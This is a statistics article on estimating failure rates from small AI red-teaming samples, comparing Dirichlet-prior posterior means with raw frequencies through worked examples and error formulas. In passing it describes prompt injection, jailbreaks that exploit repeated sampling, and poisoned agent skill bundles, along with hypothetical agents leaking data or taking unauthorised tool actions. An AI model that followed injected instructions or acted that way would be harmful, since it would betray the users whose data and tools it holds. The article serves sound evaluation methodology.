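# Dirichlet-Prior Estimates and Raw Frequencies for Failure Rates in Small AI Red-Teaming Samples

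## Outcome categories, trials and the two ways to estimate a rate

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developers' help. Red-teamers used to report mostly examples, such as a prompt that gets a model to write malware or a web page that gets an AI agent to forward someone's passwords. Now they often report a percentage as well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift towards the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successes. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found this rate in 66 of the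 76 red-teaming papers it reviewed.

Many of these percentages come from few trials. For example, a team might run an attack thirty times, sort the results into categories, and report each category's share as its rate. A Bayesian estimate instead starts from a probability distribution over the possible rates (here a Dirichlet prior) and updates it using the trial results. The two estimates can differ by several percentage points on the same thirty trials.

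### Trials and categories

A trial is one run of an attack against a system. It starts with the attacker's first move, may include many messages or tool calls, and ends when a judge (a person or a model) puts the result in exactly one outcome category. *ASPI* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a job for someone else. It uses five categories: full compliance, partial compliance, acknowledged and refused, ignored, and unclear. A category like "unclear" is needed because the shares do not add up to one if some trials have no category. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, whose annotators sorted responses to malicious tasks into refusal, partial execution and full execution. They marked responses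 that fitted none of these as "NA".

An attack category, unlike an outcome category, is the kind of attack the tester tries, such as prompt injection or role-play. It determines which trials belong in the same denominator. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *SkillSafetyBench*. They built 155 test cases around "skills", bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, and planted something hostile in or near each bundle. Each case has an attack class for the mechanism (poisoning, phishing, a backdoor) and a risk domain for the kind of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority. Jin and colleagues keep these labels separate because one mechanism can lead to several failures and one failure can have several causes. The names can still be confusing, since "data exfiltration" is an attack class in their scheme and describes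 the attacker's goal, while a data leak is an outcome.

Trials are few partly because human testers take time to produce them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty participants worked for 45 minutes each and produced 82 attack attempts, about four per person. An attempt took 6.7 conversation turns on average and as many as 26. The evaluators counted 52 attempts as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. Splitting the attempts into four or five attack categories would leave a dozen or two in each.

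Automated test cases still take work to build. SkillSafetyBench has 25 to 27 cases in each risk domain and 4 to 7 in each finer category. The joint exercise ran 156 tasks once each for every pairing of model and language, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation and note that a two-percentage-point difference in the pass rate is about three tasks. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic describes an outside test with 24 scenarios and an internal test with eight runs per model, in which an automated attacker may call the model up to 400 times per session.

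Larger totals sometimes count something other than trials. The same system card describes a contractor, Trajectory Labs, that spent about 74 hours on the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. But Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who issues a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run only one trial. To run a second, the tester has to start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. By that rule, the 6,500 requests may well amount to a few dozen trials.

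Some red-teaming samples are large. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. With that many attempts, the choice between the two estimates hardly matters, as the formula below shows.

### What the rate is a rate of

Thirty trials give thirty labels. When we call the share of one label a rate, we make a claim about trials that nobody ran, and specifying those trials takes some care.

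Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. These percentages describe the patients in the study, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns a wider population, for which they are only estimates. An attack success rate likewise describes the attacks tried and estimates the rate in a wider population, but red-teamers seldom say what that population is. Chouldechova and colleagues would have them state it as a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts: the criteria for success, a distribution over the harmful goals an attacker might have, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Together these define a probability of success, which the observed share of successful attacks estimates. Two such shares support a comparison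 if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and the test measures them properly ("measurement validity").

Their main example is a comparison that lacks this coherence. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak (an attack meant to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against the chat model Llama 2 13B, while GCG, an older attack that searches for a disruptive string to append to the prompt, succeeded on 31%. For GCG they drew one response per prompt. For their own method they drew 8 responses under each of 49 output settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of prompts for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeded. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392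 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, so the two figures estimate different quantities.

When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses climbed as the output became more random. On another set of 160 prompts, they used no jailbreak and repeated each plain request fifty times at a very random setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. Both "one shot" and "best of fifty" are reasonable to measure, but they are different kinds of trial with different true rates.

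The scoring rule matters as much. Wan and colleagues applied different evaluators to the same 520 responses from Llama 3 under the GCG attack. One widely used classifier counted 1.9% as successes and another counted 7.7%. Some of that gap is error, since the classifier with the higher figure flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Some of it comes from how success is defined. One of their judges scored harm from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Anthropic openly discloses a choice of this sort, grading partial help towards an influence operation as harmful even if the model doesn't complete the task. It also warns readers not to compare scores across risk areas, because each area has its own grading rubric.

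So a rate depends on the system, how attacks are chosen and how responses are scored. Kaur says nearly the same, and adds the threat model and the sampling protocol. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, makes a distinction that applies to the choice of attacks, between performance on the particular questions in a benchmark and performance on the larger population of similar questions. Below, the true rate p of an outcome category means its probability under a stated way of choosing attacks and running the system, which is the broader of NIST's two senses.

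It is often fair to doubt that a red-teamer who writes prompts by hand is drawing from any distribution, and Chouldechova and colleagues say their argument is not meant for red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. This objection applies equally to both estimates, because both are estimates of the same p. If nobody can say what p is, it makes no sense to ask which estimate is closer to it.

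### The two estimates

Suppose there are K outcome categories with true rates p₁, …, p_K that sum to one, and that n independent trials produce the counts x₁, …, x_K. The multinomial model gives the probability of those counts as

n! / (x₁! ⋯ x_K!) × p₁^x₁ ⋯ p_K^x_K.

The attacks can vary in difficulty. If each trial draws a fresh attack from the stated distribution, p is the average over that distribution and the formula holds. The formula fails when trials depend on one another, as they may when a tester runs one prompt repeatedly.

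The raw frequencies x/n, calculated from the trials alone, are the rates that make the observed counts most probable, so statisticians also call them the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The Bayesian estimate needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible sets of rates. The Dirichlet distribution is the usual choice for rates that sum to one. Two things fix it: a prior mean t for each category, which is that category's average rate under the prior, and a prior strength s. Its density is proportional to

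p₁^(s·t₁ − 1) ⋯ p_K^(s·t_K − 1).

A larger s concentrates the distribution more tightly around the prior mean; the variance of a single rate under the prior is t(1 − t)/(s + 1). *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the same form of the prior and also calls its strength the "equivalent sample size".

To bring in the trials, one multiplies the density by the probability of the counts. The exponents add, so that each p now carries the exponent x + s·t − 1. This is a Dirichlet distribution again, with strength n + s, and its mean for each category is

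(x + s·t) / (n + s).

That is the posterior mean, the estimate that competes with the raw frequency. Agresti and Hitchcock (2005), in *Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis*, read it in a way that makes it easy to remember: the prior acts like s extra trials, of which s·t ended in the category in question. The trials are imaginary and the fractions can be odd (half a data leak, for instance), but the estimate is just the raw frequency of the real and imaginary trials together. One can also write it as a weighted average,

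[n/(n + s)] × (x/n) + [s/(n + s)] × t,

which shows how far the estimate moves from the raw frequency towards the prior mean. This movement is called shrinkage. It fades as n grows. The public competition with its 250,000 attempts averaged roughly 19,000 per model, and there a prior worth five trials would get a weight of about 0.0003. In a sample of thirty it gets a weight of 0.14.

The method already appears in work on evaluating language models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) puts a Dirichlet prior on graded answers to test questions, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) includes the same model for outcomes with more than two levels. When K = 2, this model is the Beta-binomial, the standard Bayesian treatment of a single proportion.

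Someone still has to choose t and s. Four default priors set every prior mean to 1/K and differ only in strength:

- The uniform prior has strength K, one imaginary trial per category. Laplace used it for two outcomes in 1774, and De Morgan extended the estimate to more in 1847.
- The Jeffreys prior has strength K/2, or half a trial per category.
- The Perks prior, from 1947, has strength 1, so that all the categories share a single imaginary trial.
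- The Haldane prior has strength 0. It is not a proper probability distribution, but the formula still works and returns the raw frequency.

Each has its advocates, and the differences between them grow with the number of categories.

### Thirty trials, five outcomes

In an invented example, a tester runs a prompt-injection attack 30 times against an agent that can use tools. The agent refuses 24 times, complies partly 3 times, complies fully twice and leaks data once. The tester also defined a category in advance for unauthorised tool actions, but none occur. So n = 30, K = 5, and every default prior has a mean of 0.2 for each category.

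| Outcome category | Count | Raw frequency (Haldane, s = 0) | Uniform (s = 5) | Jeffreys (s = 2.5) | Perks (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 24 | 0.800 | 0.714 | 0.754 | 0.781 |
| Partial compliance | 3 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.103 |
| Full compliance | 2 | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| Data leak | 1 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Unauthorised tool action | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.006 |

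For refusals, the uniform prior gives (24 + 1)/(30 + 5) = 25/35 = 0.714, the Jeffreys prior 24.5/32.5 = 0.754 and the Perks prior 24.2/31 = 0.781. For the empty category, the three priors give 1/35, 0.5/32.5 and 0.2/31. Every entry moves towards 0.2, so the estimate for refusals falls and the other four rise. For the same thirty transcripts, the combined rate of all outcomes other than refusal is 20% in the raw column and 28.6% under the uniform prior.

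The raw frequency looks worst in the bottom row, where it is zero. Agresti and Hitchcock remark that zero is usually an unappealing estimate for a category that merely failed to turn up. An agent that takes an unauthorised action in 2% of trials has a better than even chance of taking none in thirty trials (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). But the Dirichlet-prior estimate of 0.029 rests on only one imaginary trial, and zero is exactly right if the agent has no tool with which to do the damage.

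The usual way to compare the columns' errors is to imagine repeating the whole test many times on the same system. The bias of an estimate is its average over those repetitions minus the true rate. Its variance is the average squared difference between the estimate and that average. The average squared error, measured from the true rate, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The total squared error is the sum of these average squared errors over all outcome categories.

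A smaller test shows how bias and variance trade off. Suppose a system complies at a true rate of 0.3, and the test has ten trials with two possible outcomes. The raw frequency averages 0.3 over repetitions, so it has no bias and its mean squared error equals its variance, 0.3 × 0.7/10 = 0.021. The posterior mean under the uniform prior is (x + 1)/12. It averages 4/12 = 0.333, a bias of 0.033, but its variance is only (10/12)² × 0.021 = 0.0146. Adding the squared bias of 0.0011 gives a mean squared error of 0.0157, about a quarter less than that of the raw frequency, because the reduction in variance is larger than the squared bias.

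If the true rate is 0.1 and nothing else changes, the raw frequency has a squared error of 0.0090. The posterior mean has a larger squared error of 0.0107, the sum of its variance (0.0063) and squared bias (0.0044).

Agresti and Hitchcock write that Bayesian estimates, though slightly biased, usually have a smaller total squared error than the raw frequencies, but not for every set of true rates. The exception may apply to a well-defended AI system that refuses nearly everything, because its true rates are far from the equal shares at the centre of all four default priors. Which column of the table is closer to the truth on average therefore depends on the system being tested.

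## When the posterior mean has lower squared error than the raw frequency

The tester does not know the true rates, but a simple, exact formula gives each estimate's total squared error in terms of them. The tester can use these formulas to work out for which kinds of system each estimate has the lower error.

### The error of each estimate

Take one outcome category with true rate p. Over n independent trials its count x averages np and has variance np(1 − p). The raw frequency x/n therefore averages p, which means it has no bias, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Adding this up over all the categories, whose rates sum to one, gives the total squared error of the raw frequencies:

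(1 − Σp²)/n.

Here Σp², the sum of the squared true rates, measures how concentrated the outcomes are. With five categories, it ranges from 0.2 when all outcomes are equally likely to 1 when the system always does the same thing. If a system refuses every attack, every test gives thirty refusals, so the raw frequencies have no error.

The posterior mean (x + s·t)/(n + s) averages (np + s·t)/(n + s). Subtracting p leaves a bias of s(t − p)/(n + s). The variance is np(1 − p)/(n + s)², which is smaller than the variance of the raw frequency because the imaginary trials enlarge the denominator and add no noise. Squaring the bias, adding the variance and summing over categories gives

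[n(1 − Σp²) + s²Σ(t − p)²] / (n + s)².

A stronger prior lowers the squared error by enlarging the denominator, but raises it by multiplying the squared distance between the prior mean and the true rates by a larger factor.

The posterior mean does better when the second formula is smaller than the first. Multiplying both by n(n + s)² and cancelling the term they share leaves

n·s²·Σ(t − p)² < (2ns + s²)(1 − Σp²),

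and dividing by n·s² gives the condition

Σ(t − p)² < (1 − Σp²)(2/s + 1/n).

The left side is the squared distance between the prior mean and the true rates. The right side is the variance of a single trial multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the prior gets stronger. For one category, the same steps give (t − p)² < p(1 − p)(2/s + 1/n).

When the prior is weak, the number of trials has little effect on the allowance, because it appears only in the term 1/n, which is much smaller than 2/s. With the uniform prior on five categories, the allowance is 2/5 + 1/30, or about 0.43, for thirty trials and about 0.40 for three hundred. More trials bring the two estimates closer together but seldom change which one has the lower error.

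Solving the one-category condition for p gives a range of true rates within which each default prior helps. For n = 30 and K = 5, where every prior mean is 0.2, the ranges are:

| Default prior | Strength s | Lower error than the raw frequency if the true rate is between |
|---|---|---|
| Perks | 1 | 1.7% and 78.5% |
| Jeffreys | 2.5 | 3.4% and 63.9% |
| Uniform | 5 | 5.3% and 52.9% |

The condition also explains the earlier ten-trial test with two outcomes, in which the uniform prior reduced the error at a true rate of 30% and increased it at 10%. With ten trials, this prior reduces the error when the true rate is between about 14% and 86%. For large samples with two outcomes, de Campos and Benavoli's *Inference with Multinomial Data* gives a range of 15% to 85%.

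### A spread-out system and a mostly safe one

Two hypothetical systems illustrate how large the differences can be. Both have the five outcome categories from the earlier example, and the tester runs thirty trials on each.

The first system's outcomes are spread out. It refuses 40% of the time, complies partly 20%, complies fully 15%, leaks data 15% and takes an unauthorised action 10%. The squares of these rates sum to 0.255, so the raw frequencies have a total squared error of 0.745/30 = 0.0248. When all the prior means are equal, Σ(t − p)² is just Σp² − 1/K, which here is 0.055. For the uniform prior the error is

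(30 × 0.745 + 25 × 0.055)/35² = 23.725/1225 = 0.0194.

The second system is mostly safe. In the same order, its rates are 90%, 5%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5%. The squares sum to 0.81365, the raw error is 0.18635/30 = 0.0062, and the squared distance from the prior mean is 0.61365, eleven times what it was. The uniform prior now gives

(30 × 0.18635 + 25 × 0.61365)/35² = 20.932/1225 = 0.0171.

| Estimate | Error, spread-out system | Relative to raw | Error, mostly safe system | Relative to raw |
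|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 0.0248 | 1 | 0.0062 | 1 |
| Perks (s = 1) | 0.0233 | 0.94 | 0.0065 | 1.04 |
| Jeffreys (s = 2.5) | 0.0215 | 0.87 | 0.0089 | 1.44 |
| Uniform (s = 5) | 0.0194 | 0.78 | 0.0171 | 2.75 |

The four estimates rank in opposite order on the two systems. On the spread-out system, the uniform prior cuts the raw frequency's squared error by 22%, Jeffreys by 13% and Perks by 6%. On the mostly safe system, all three priors increase the error, and the uniform prior nearly triples it.

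Dividing the total squared error by five and taking the square root gives a typical error per category. For the spread-out system, this error falls from 7.0 percentage points with raw frequencies to 6.2 with the uniform prior. For the mostly safe system, it rises from 3.5 points to 5.8.

Most of the added squared error on the mostly safe system comes from the refusal category. The system refuses 27 times in thirty trials on average, and (27 + 1)/35 is 0.80. A tester using the uniform prior will therefore report an average failure rate of 20% when the true rate is 10%. The squared error grows by a larger factor for the rarest outcome, which has a true rate of 0.005. The raw frequency has a squared error of 0.005 × 0.995/30 = 0.000166. The uniform prior gives a bias of 5 × 0.195/35 = 0.0279 and a squared error, including variance, of 0.000898, which is 5.4 times the raw figure. Even if the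 outcome never occurs in the sample, the estimate is 1/35, nearly six times the true rate.

The uniform prior increases the error in every category of the mostly safe system, including the 5% category, which falls just outside the range in the first table. In the spread-out system, all five rates lie inside that range, so the prior reduces the error in every category.

Total squared error can fall while the error in one category rises, so de Campos and Benavoli use a stricter criterion. The error must not rise for any category or for any weighted sum of categories, such as the combined rate of partial and full compliance. This holds when Σ(p − t)²/p does not exceed 2/s + 1/n. Under the uniform prior, the spread-out system meets this condition, with a sum of 0.23 against a limit of 0.43. The mostly safe system fails it, with a sum of 11.8. The 0.5% category contributes 7.6 of that because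 its squared gap is divided by a very small p. If any category's true rate is zero and its prior mean is not, no positive prior strength meets the condition.

On the mostly safe system, the uniform prior gives a higher squared error than the raw frequencies at every sample size, including the small samples for which people often recommend a prior. If the tester runs one trial and the system refuses, the estimated refusal rate is 100% from the raw frequency and 2/6, or 33%, with the uniform prior, while the true rate is 90%. Over repeated one-trial tests, the total squared error averages 0.43 with the uniform prior and 0.19 with the raw frequencies. The uniform prior's error is still 23% higher with three hundred trials and 2% higher with three thousand.

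### The best prior strength

Since both effects of the strength are in the formula, one can look for the s that balances them. Setting the derivative of the posterior mean's error with respect to s to zero leaves s·Σ(t − p)² = 1 − Σp², so the best strength is

s* = (1 − Σp²) / Σ(t − p)².

Agresti and Hitchcock credit this formula to work that includes Fienberg and Holland's *Simultaneous Estimation of Multinomial Cell Probabilities* (1973). The formula doesn't depend on the number of trials, so for a given system and prior mean, the best prior strength is the same after ten trials as after a thousand.

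Substituting s* into the error formula gives (1 − Σp²)/(n + s*), which is the raw frequency's error with n + s* trials instead of n. A prior of the best strength therefore reduces error as much as s* extra trials would. On the spread-out system, s* is 0.745/0.055 = 13.5, so a tester who happened to choose that strength would get the accuracy of 43.5 trials from 30, a 31% reduction in error. All the default priors are weaker than this, which is why the strongest of them did best on that system.

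On the mostly safe system, the best strength s* is 0.18635/0.61365 = 0.30. Even the ideal prior of this kind is worth less than a third of a trial and cuts the error by only 1%. By the earlier condition, a prior with equal means has lower error than the raw frequency only if its strength is below about 0.61. In general, the break-even strength is 2s*/(1 − s*/n) when s* is less than n. This is slightly more than twice s* when s* is tiny compared with n, and a larger multiple as s* gets closer to n. On the spread-out system, the break-even strength is about 49, or 3.6 times s*, so a tester could set the strength far above s* and still get lower error than the raw frequency.

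The same formula explains the results of a simulation in *Model-based Bayesian methods for estimating cell proportions in cross-classification tables* (Agresti and Chuang, 1989), which compared raw frequencies with estimates that shrink towards a fitted statistical model. The advantage of shrinkage grew as the sample got smaller and as the model came closer to the truth. Adding s* trials to a sample helps more when n is small, and s* is larger when the prior mean is close to the true rates.

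The tester cannot calculate s* to choose a strength, because s* depends on the true rates, which the test is meant to estimate. Fienberg and Holland substitute the raw frequencies for the true rates, so the resulting strength is a noisy estimate.

The prior's mean matters as well as its strength. The default priors do badly on the mostly safe system because their mean is 20% for each outcome. With a prior mean of 80% for refusals and 5% for each of the other four outcomes, the squared distance between the prior mean and the true rates drops from 0.614 to 0.014. A prior strength of 5 then gives a squared error of 0.0048, which is 22% lower than the raw frequency's. This prior mean is still ten percentage points off on refusals and puts the rarest outcome at ten times its true rate. A roughly correct prior mean is therefore enough, provided the tester has some reason to expect refusals before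 running the test. Results from other evaluations could provide that reason, and *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates its prior mean from public evaluations.

### Why the uniform prior is optimal on average

If systems are drawn at random, with every set of five rates equally likely, then no estimate has a lower average squared error than the posterior mean under the uniform prior. For any given counts, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average true rate of the systems that could have produced them, weighted by how likely each was to do so. That average is the posterior mean. Since this holds for every possible set of counts, the posterior mean also minimizes the error averaged over all the systems.

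The gain is easy to work out. When all sets of K rates are equally likely, Σp² averages 2/(K + 1), or 1/3 for five categories. The raw frequency's average error is then (2/3)/30 = 0.0222. The squared distance from the prior mean averages 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15, so the uniform prior's average error is

(30 × 2/3 + 25 × 2/15)/35² = 23.33/1225 = 0.0190,

which is one-seventh lower.

This guarantee holds for any Dirichlet prior if systems occur in the proportions that the prior describes, so it matters whether those proportions are plausible. The uniform prior, which *Don't Pass@k* describes as "no prior knowledge", treats all sets of rates alike, but it makes high refusal rates very unlikely. With five categories, the probability that a given rate exceeds 90% is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. A tester who adopts this prior therefore assumes that almost no systems refuse more than nine attacks in ten,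 which is hard to accept given that developers train their models to refuse such requests.

Averaging over the systems that the tester thinks likely may be more useful. If the two systems above were the only candidates, the uniform prior would lower squared error by 0.0055 on the spread-out system and raise it by 0.0109 on the mostly safe one. The tester would need to be at least 67% confident of facing the spread-out system to prefer the uniform prior to the raw frequency. This threshold is 45% for the Jeffreys prior and 14% for the Perks prior. The Perks threshold is so low because that prior lowers error by a fair amount on the spread-out system and barely raises it on the mostly safe one, which makes it the easiest of the three to defend here.

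### How far "usually" goes

Agresti and Hitchcock state that Bayesian estimates usually have a smaller total error than raw frequencies. They note an exception when a category's true rate is exactly zero, because the raw frequency is then always zero too and no other estimate can do better. This exception applies only to that category, which may have little effect on the total error. For example, if a system never takes unauthorised actions and its other four outcomes are equally likely, the uniform prior always overestimates the rate of unauthorised actions, but its total error is still 22% lower than the raw frequency's.

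The exception covers rates near zero as well as rates of exactly zero. With equal prior means, the posterior mean has lower total squared error than the raw frequency when Σp² is below a limit. For thirty trials and five categories, that limit is 0.442 for the uniform prior, 0.564 for Jeffreys and 0.736 for Perks. The uniform prior therefore gives higher total squared error than the raw frequency whenever one outcome has a rate above about 66%, regardless of the other four rates. The corresponding rate is 75% for Jeffreys and 86% for Perks.

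Fienberg and Holland (1972), in *On the choice of flattening constants for estimating multinomial probabilities*, similarly interpret a choice of prior strength by the largest number of "small" rates a system can have while smoothing still helps. In the simplest case, some outcomes never occur and the others are equally likely. For a five-category system, the uniform prior helps when two outcomes never occur, but not when three never occur, which makes Σp² 0.5. The Jeffreys and Perks priors still help when three never occur. When four never occur, the system always produces the same outcome, and any positive prior strength increases the squared error.

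How often smoothing helps in practice depends on what people use it for. Fienberg and Holland (1973) estimated the strength of the smoothing from the counts and found the result better than the raw frequencies "in most situations", and generally better for tables with very many sparsely filled categories. Unlike those tables, a red-teaming test with five outcomes has few categories, and often one of them dominates.

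Some red-teaming results favor the posterior mean and others favor the raw frequency. If the shares from the participatory sessions described earlier (52, 14 and 16 of 82 attempts) were the true rates, Σp² would be 0.47. The posterior mean under a uniform prior on three categories would then have the lower squared error, because for 82 trials it does so whenever Σp² is below 0.60. For the Llama 3 responses that Wan and colleagues re-scored, the two classifiers gave success rates of 1.9% and 7.7%. Both are well outside the 15% to 85% range in which the posterior mean has lower error for two outcomes, so the raw frequency would have been the better estimate for that system and attack whichever classifier was right.

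### No estimate is best for every system

No estimate, whether or not it is a posterior mean, has lower squared error than the raw frequency for every system. Statisticians call an estimate admissible if no rival has error at least as low for every set of true rates and strictly lower for some. Johnson showed in 1971 that the raw frequency is admissible for two outcomes, and Alam (1979), in *Estimation of Multinomial Probabilities*, extended this to any number of outcomes.

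With two outcomes, an estimator whose squared error is never higher than that of the raw frequency x/n must be the raw frequency itself. If the system never fails, every test gives x = 0 and the raw frequency is exactly right, so the estimator must also give 0 when x = 0. By the same reasoning, it must give 1 when x = n. For the counts in between, consider the average of the squared error over all true rates p, with weights proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which is the Haldane prior. The estimate that minimises this average for a count x is the mean of a distribution proportional to p^(x − 1)(1 − p)^(n − x − 1), which is x/n. An estimator that gave any other value would have a higher average error than the raw frequency, and so a higher error at some true rate. With more outcomes, one can repeat the argument for systems that produce only one of them, then for systems that produce two, and so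 on.

Johnson's full theorem describes all the admissible estimates of a single rate. In the version Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989) give in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, each of these estimates behaves like a posterior mean for counts in the middle of the range, and may equal exactly 0 for low counts and exactly 1 for high ones. The raw frequency has this form, equaling 0 only when the count is zero and 1 only when the count equals the sample size.

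The result may surprise readers who know Stein's work from the 1950s. Stein showed that when estimating three or more means from normally distributed measurements, a shrinkage estimate can have lower total error than the raw averages whatever the true means are. Agresti and Hitchcock mention this work as a reason to expect something similar for rates. Alam (1978) passes on Johnson's explanation of why rates differ, which is that the raw frequency's error is already small near the boundary, where one outcome is nearly certain. Normal means have no such boundary. Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space*, proved more generally that when each of several problems has only finitely many possible results, combining admissible estimates for them always gives an admissible estimate of the whole. Red-teaming counts meet this condition; thirty trials and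 five categories, for example, allow 46,376 different sets of counts. So even a team that tests several attack categories at once cannot find an estimate that does better than the raw frequencies for every possible combination of true rates.

Admissibility is only a weak reason to prefer the raw frequency. The posterior means under the uniform, Jeffreys and Perks priors are also admissible. So is an estimate that ignores the trials and always puts every outcome at 20%, because no other estimate has zero error when all five rates are 20%. Johnson's result means that any estimate with lower error than the raw frequency on some systems has higher error on others. It gives no reason to think that a red-teamer will meet the systems where the raw frequency does better.

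### Guarding against the worst case

A tester who cannot say which systems are likely might look for the estimate whose largest possible error is as small as it can be. Statisticians call this the minimax estimate, and for total squared error it is also a posterior mean. With equal prior means, the numerator of the error formula is

n(1 − Σp²) + s²(Σp² − 1/K) = n − s²/K + (s² − n)Σp².

If s² = n, the last term disappears and the error no longer depends on the true rates. The strength is then √n, which for thirty trials is 5.48, and the error for every system is

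(1 − 1/K)/(√n + 1)² = 0.8/41.95 = 0.0191.

This estimate is minimax because its error is constant. If another estimate's largest error were below 0.0191, its average error over systems drawn from the Dirichlet prior with strength √n would also be below 0.0191. But the posterior mean has the lowest possible average error over those systems, which is 0.0191. Steinhaus (1957) and Trybula (1958), in *Some Problems of Simultaneous Minimax Estimation*, found minimax estimates for a more general error, in which some categories can count for more than others.

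With thirty trials, the raw frequency's largest expected squared error is 0.8/30 = 0.0267, which it reaches when all five outcomes are equally likely. The minimax estimate lowers this maximum by 28%, which a red-teamer might well want. The improvement shrinks as the sample grows, and with three thousand trials it is under 4%. According to *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016), almost nobody uses the minimax estimate because the improvement is slight, but that is true only of large samples.

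The stronger objection is that the minimax estimate protects against the wrong case. The raw frequency's worst case is a system whose five outcomes are equally likely. The minimax estimate reduces the error there but is less accurate than the raw frequency on systems that nearly always do the same thing. On the spread-out system it cuts the error by 23%, slightly more than the uniform prior does. On the mostly safe system its error is 0.0191, which is 3.1 times the raw frequency's and higher than under any of the default priors. If a system refuses every attack, the minimax estimate of its refusal rate after thirty trials will be 88% every time anyone runs the test. The uniform prior has nearly the same strength here, 5 against 5.48, and would match the minimax estimate exactly at 25 trials, so a tester who uses it in a test of this size is close to guarding against the worst case without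 intending to.

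## How the default prior and the number of categories change the result

In the running example, 30 trials produced 24 refusals and 6 failures of various kinds, so the raw total failure rate is 20%. With five outcome categories, four-fifths of the imaginary trials in each default prior are failures. The Perks estimate is therefore (6 + 0.8)/31 = 22%, the Jeffreys estimate is (6 + 2)/32.5 = 25% and the uniform estimate is (6 + 4)/35 = 29%. These differences come partly from the strength of the prior and partly from how many kinds of failure the tester chose to list.

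### What each default prior assumes

All the default priors have the same mean, which with five categories is a refusal rate of 20% and a failure rate of 80%. They differ in how far a system's rates are likely to be from that mean. The table gives three probabilities under each prior, before the tester runs any trials.

| Prior | Refusal rate above 90% | A given outcome rarer than 1% | Thirty refusals in thirty trials |
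|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (s = 5) | 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 1 in 46,376 |
| Jeffreys (s = 2.5) | 1 in 260 | 15% | 1 in 1,281 |
| Perks (s = 1) | 1 in 26 | 37% | 1 in 70 |

The first two columns come from the distribution of a single rate, which is beta with parameters s/5 and 4s/5. The last column comes from multiplying the predicted probabilities of refusal in 30 successive trials. After i refusals in a row, the next refusal has probability (i + s/5)/(i + s), where i runs from 0 to 29. Under the uniform prior, every possible set of counts is equally likely, so the product equals one divided by the number of such sets.

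The uniform prior gives thirty refusals in a row a probability of 1 in 46,376, which a red-teamer who has ever seen such a run will find hard to accept. But the Perks prior is not neutral either, because it gives a 37% probability that any particular outcome, such as a data leak, happens in fewer than 1% of trials. Lowering the prior's strength replaces the assumption that outcomes are spread out with the assumption that one or two of them dominate.

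The Haldane prior is the extreme case, reached as the prior's strength falls to zero and all the probability moves to systems that always do the same thing. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) point out in *Overall Objective Priors* that this prior gives no proper posterior distribution if any category is empty. The running example has an empty category, so the Haldane prior gives point estimates for the example but no credible intervals.

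*A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) traces the uniform prior to Laplace's principle of indifference, under which someone who knows only that a quantity lies in some set should treat all the values in the set alike. The usual objection is that the result depends on which quantity one picks. Suppose there are two outcomes and the tester is indifferent about the failure rate p, the probability that a single attack succeeds. The probability that at least one of ten independent attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which exceeds one half whenever p is above 6.7%. The tester is therefore 93% sure that this ten-attack probability exceeds one half. A tester who was instead indifferent about the ten-attack probability would get a different prior for p.

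Jeffreys proposed his rule in the 1930s to remove this dependence. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown rates. When the tester switches scales, this square root changes as a probability density must, so the prior is the same whichever quantity the calculation starts from. For K outcome categories, the rule gives a density proportional to 1/√(p₁ ⋯ p_K), which is the Dirichlet prior with half an imaginary trial per category. In a 2025 talk, *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, Berger calls the rule great for a single unknown and bad for several.

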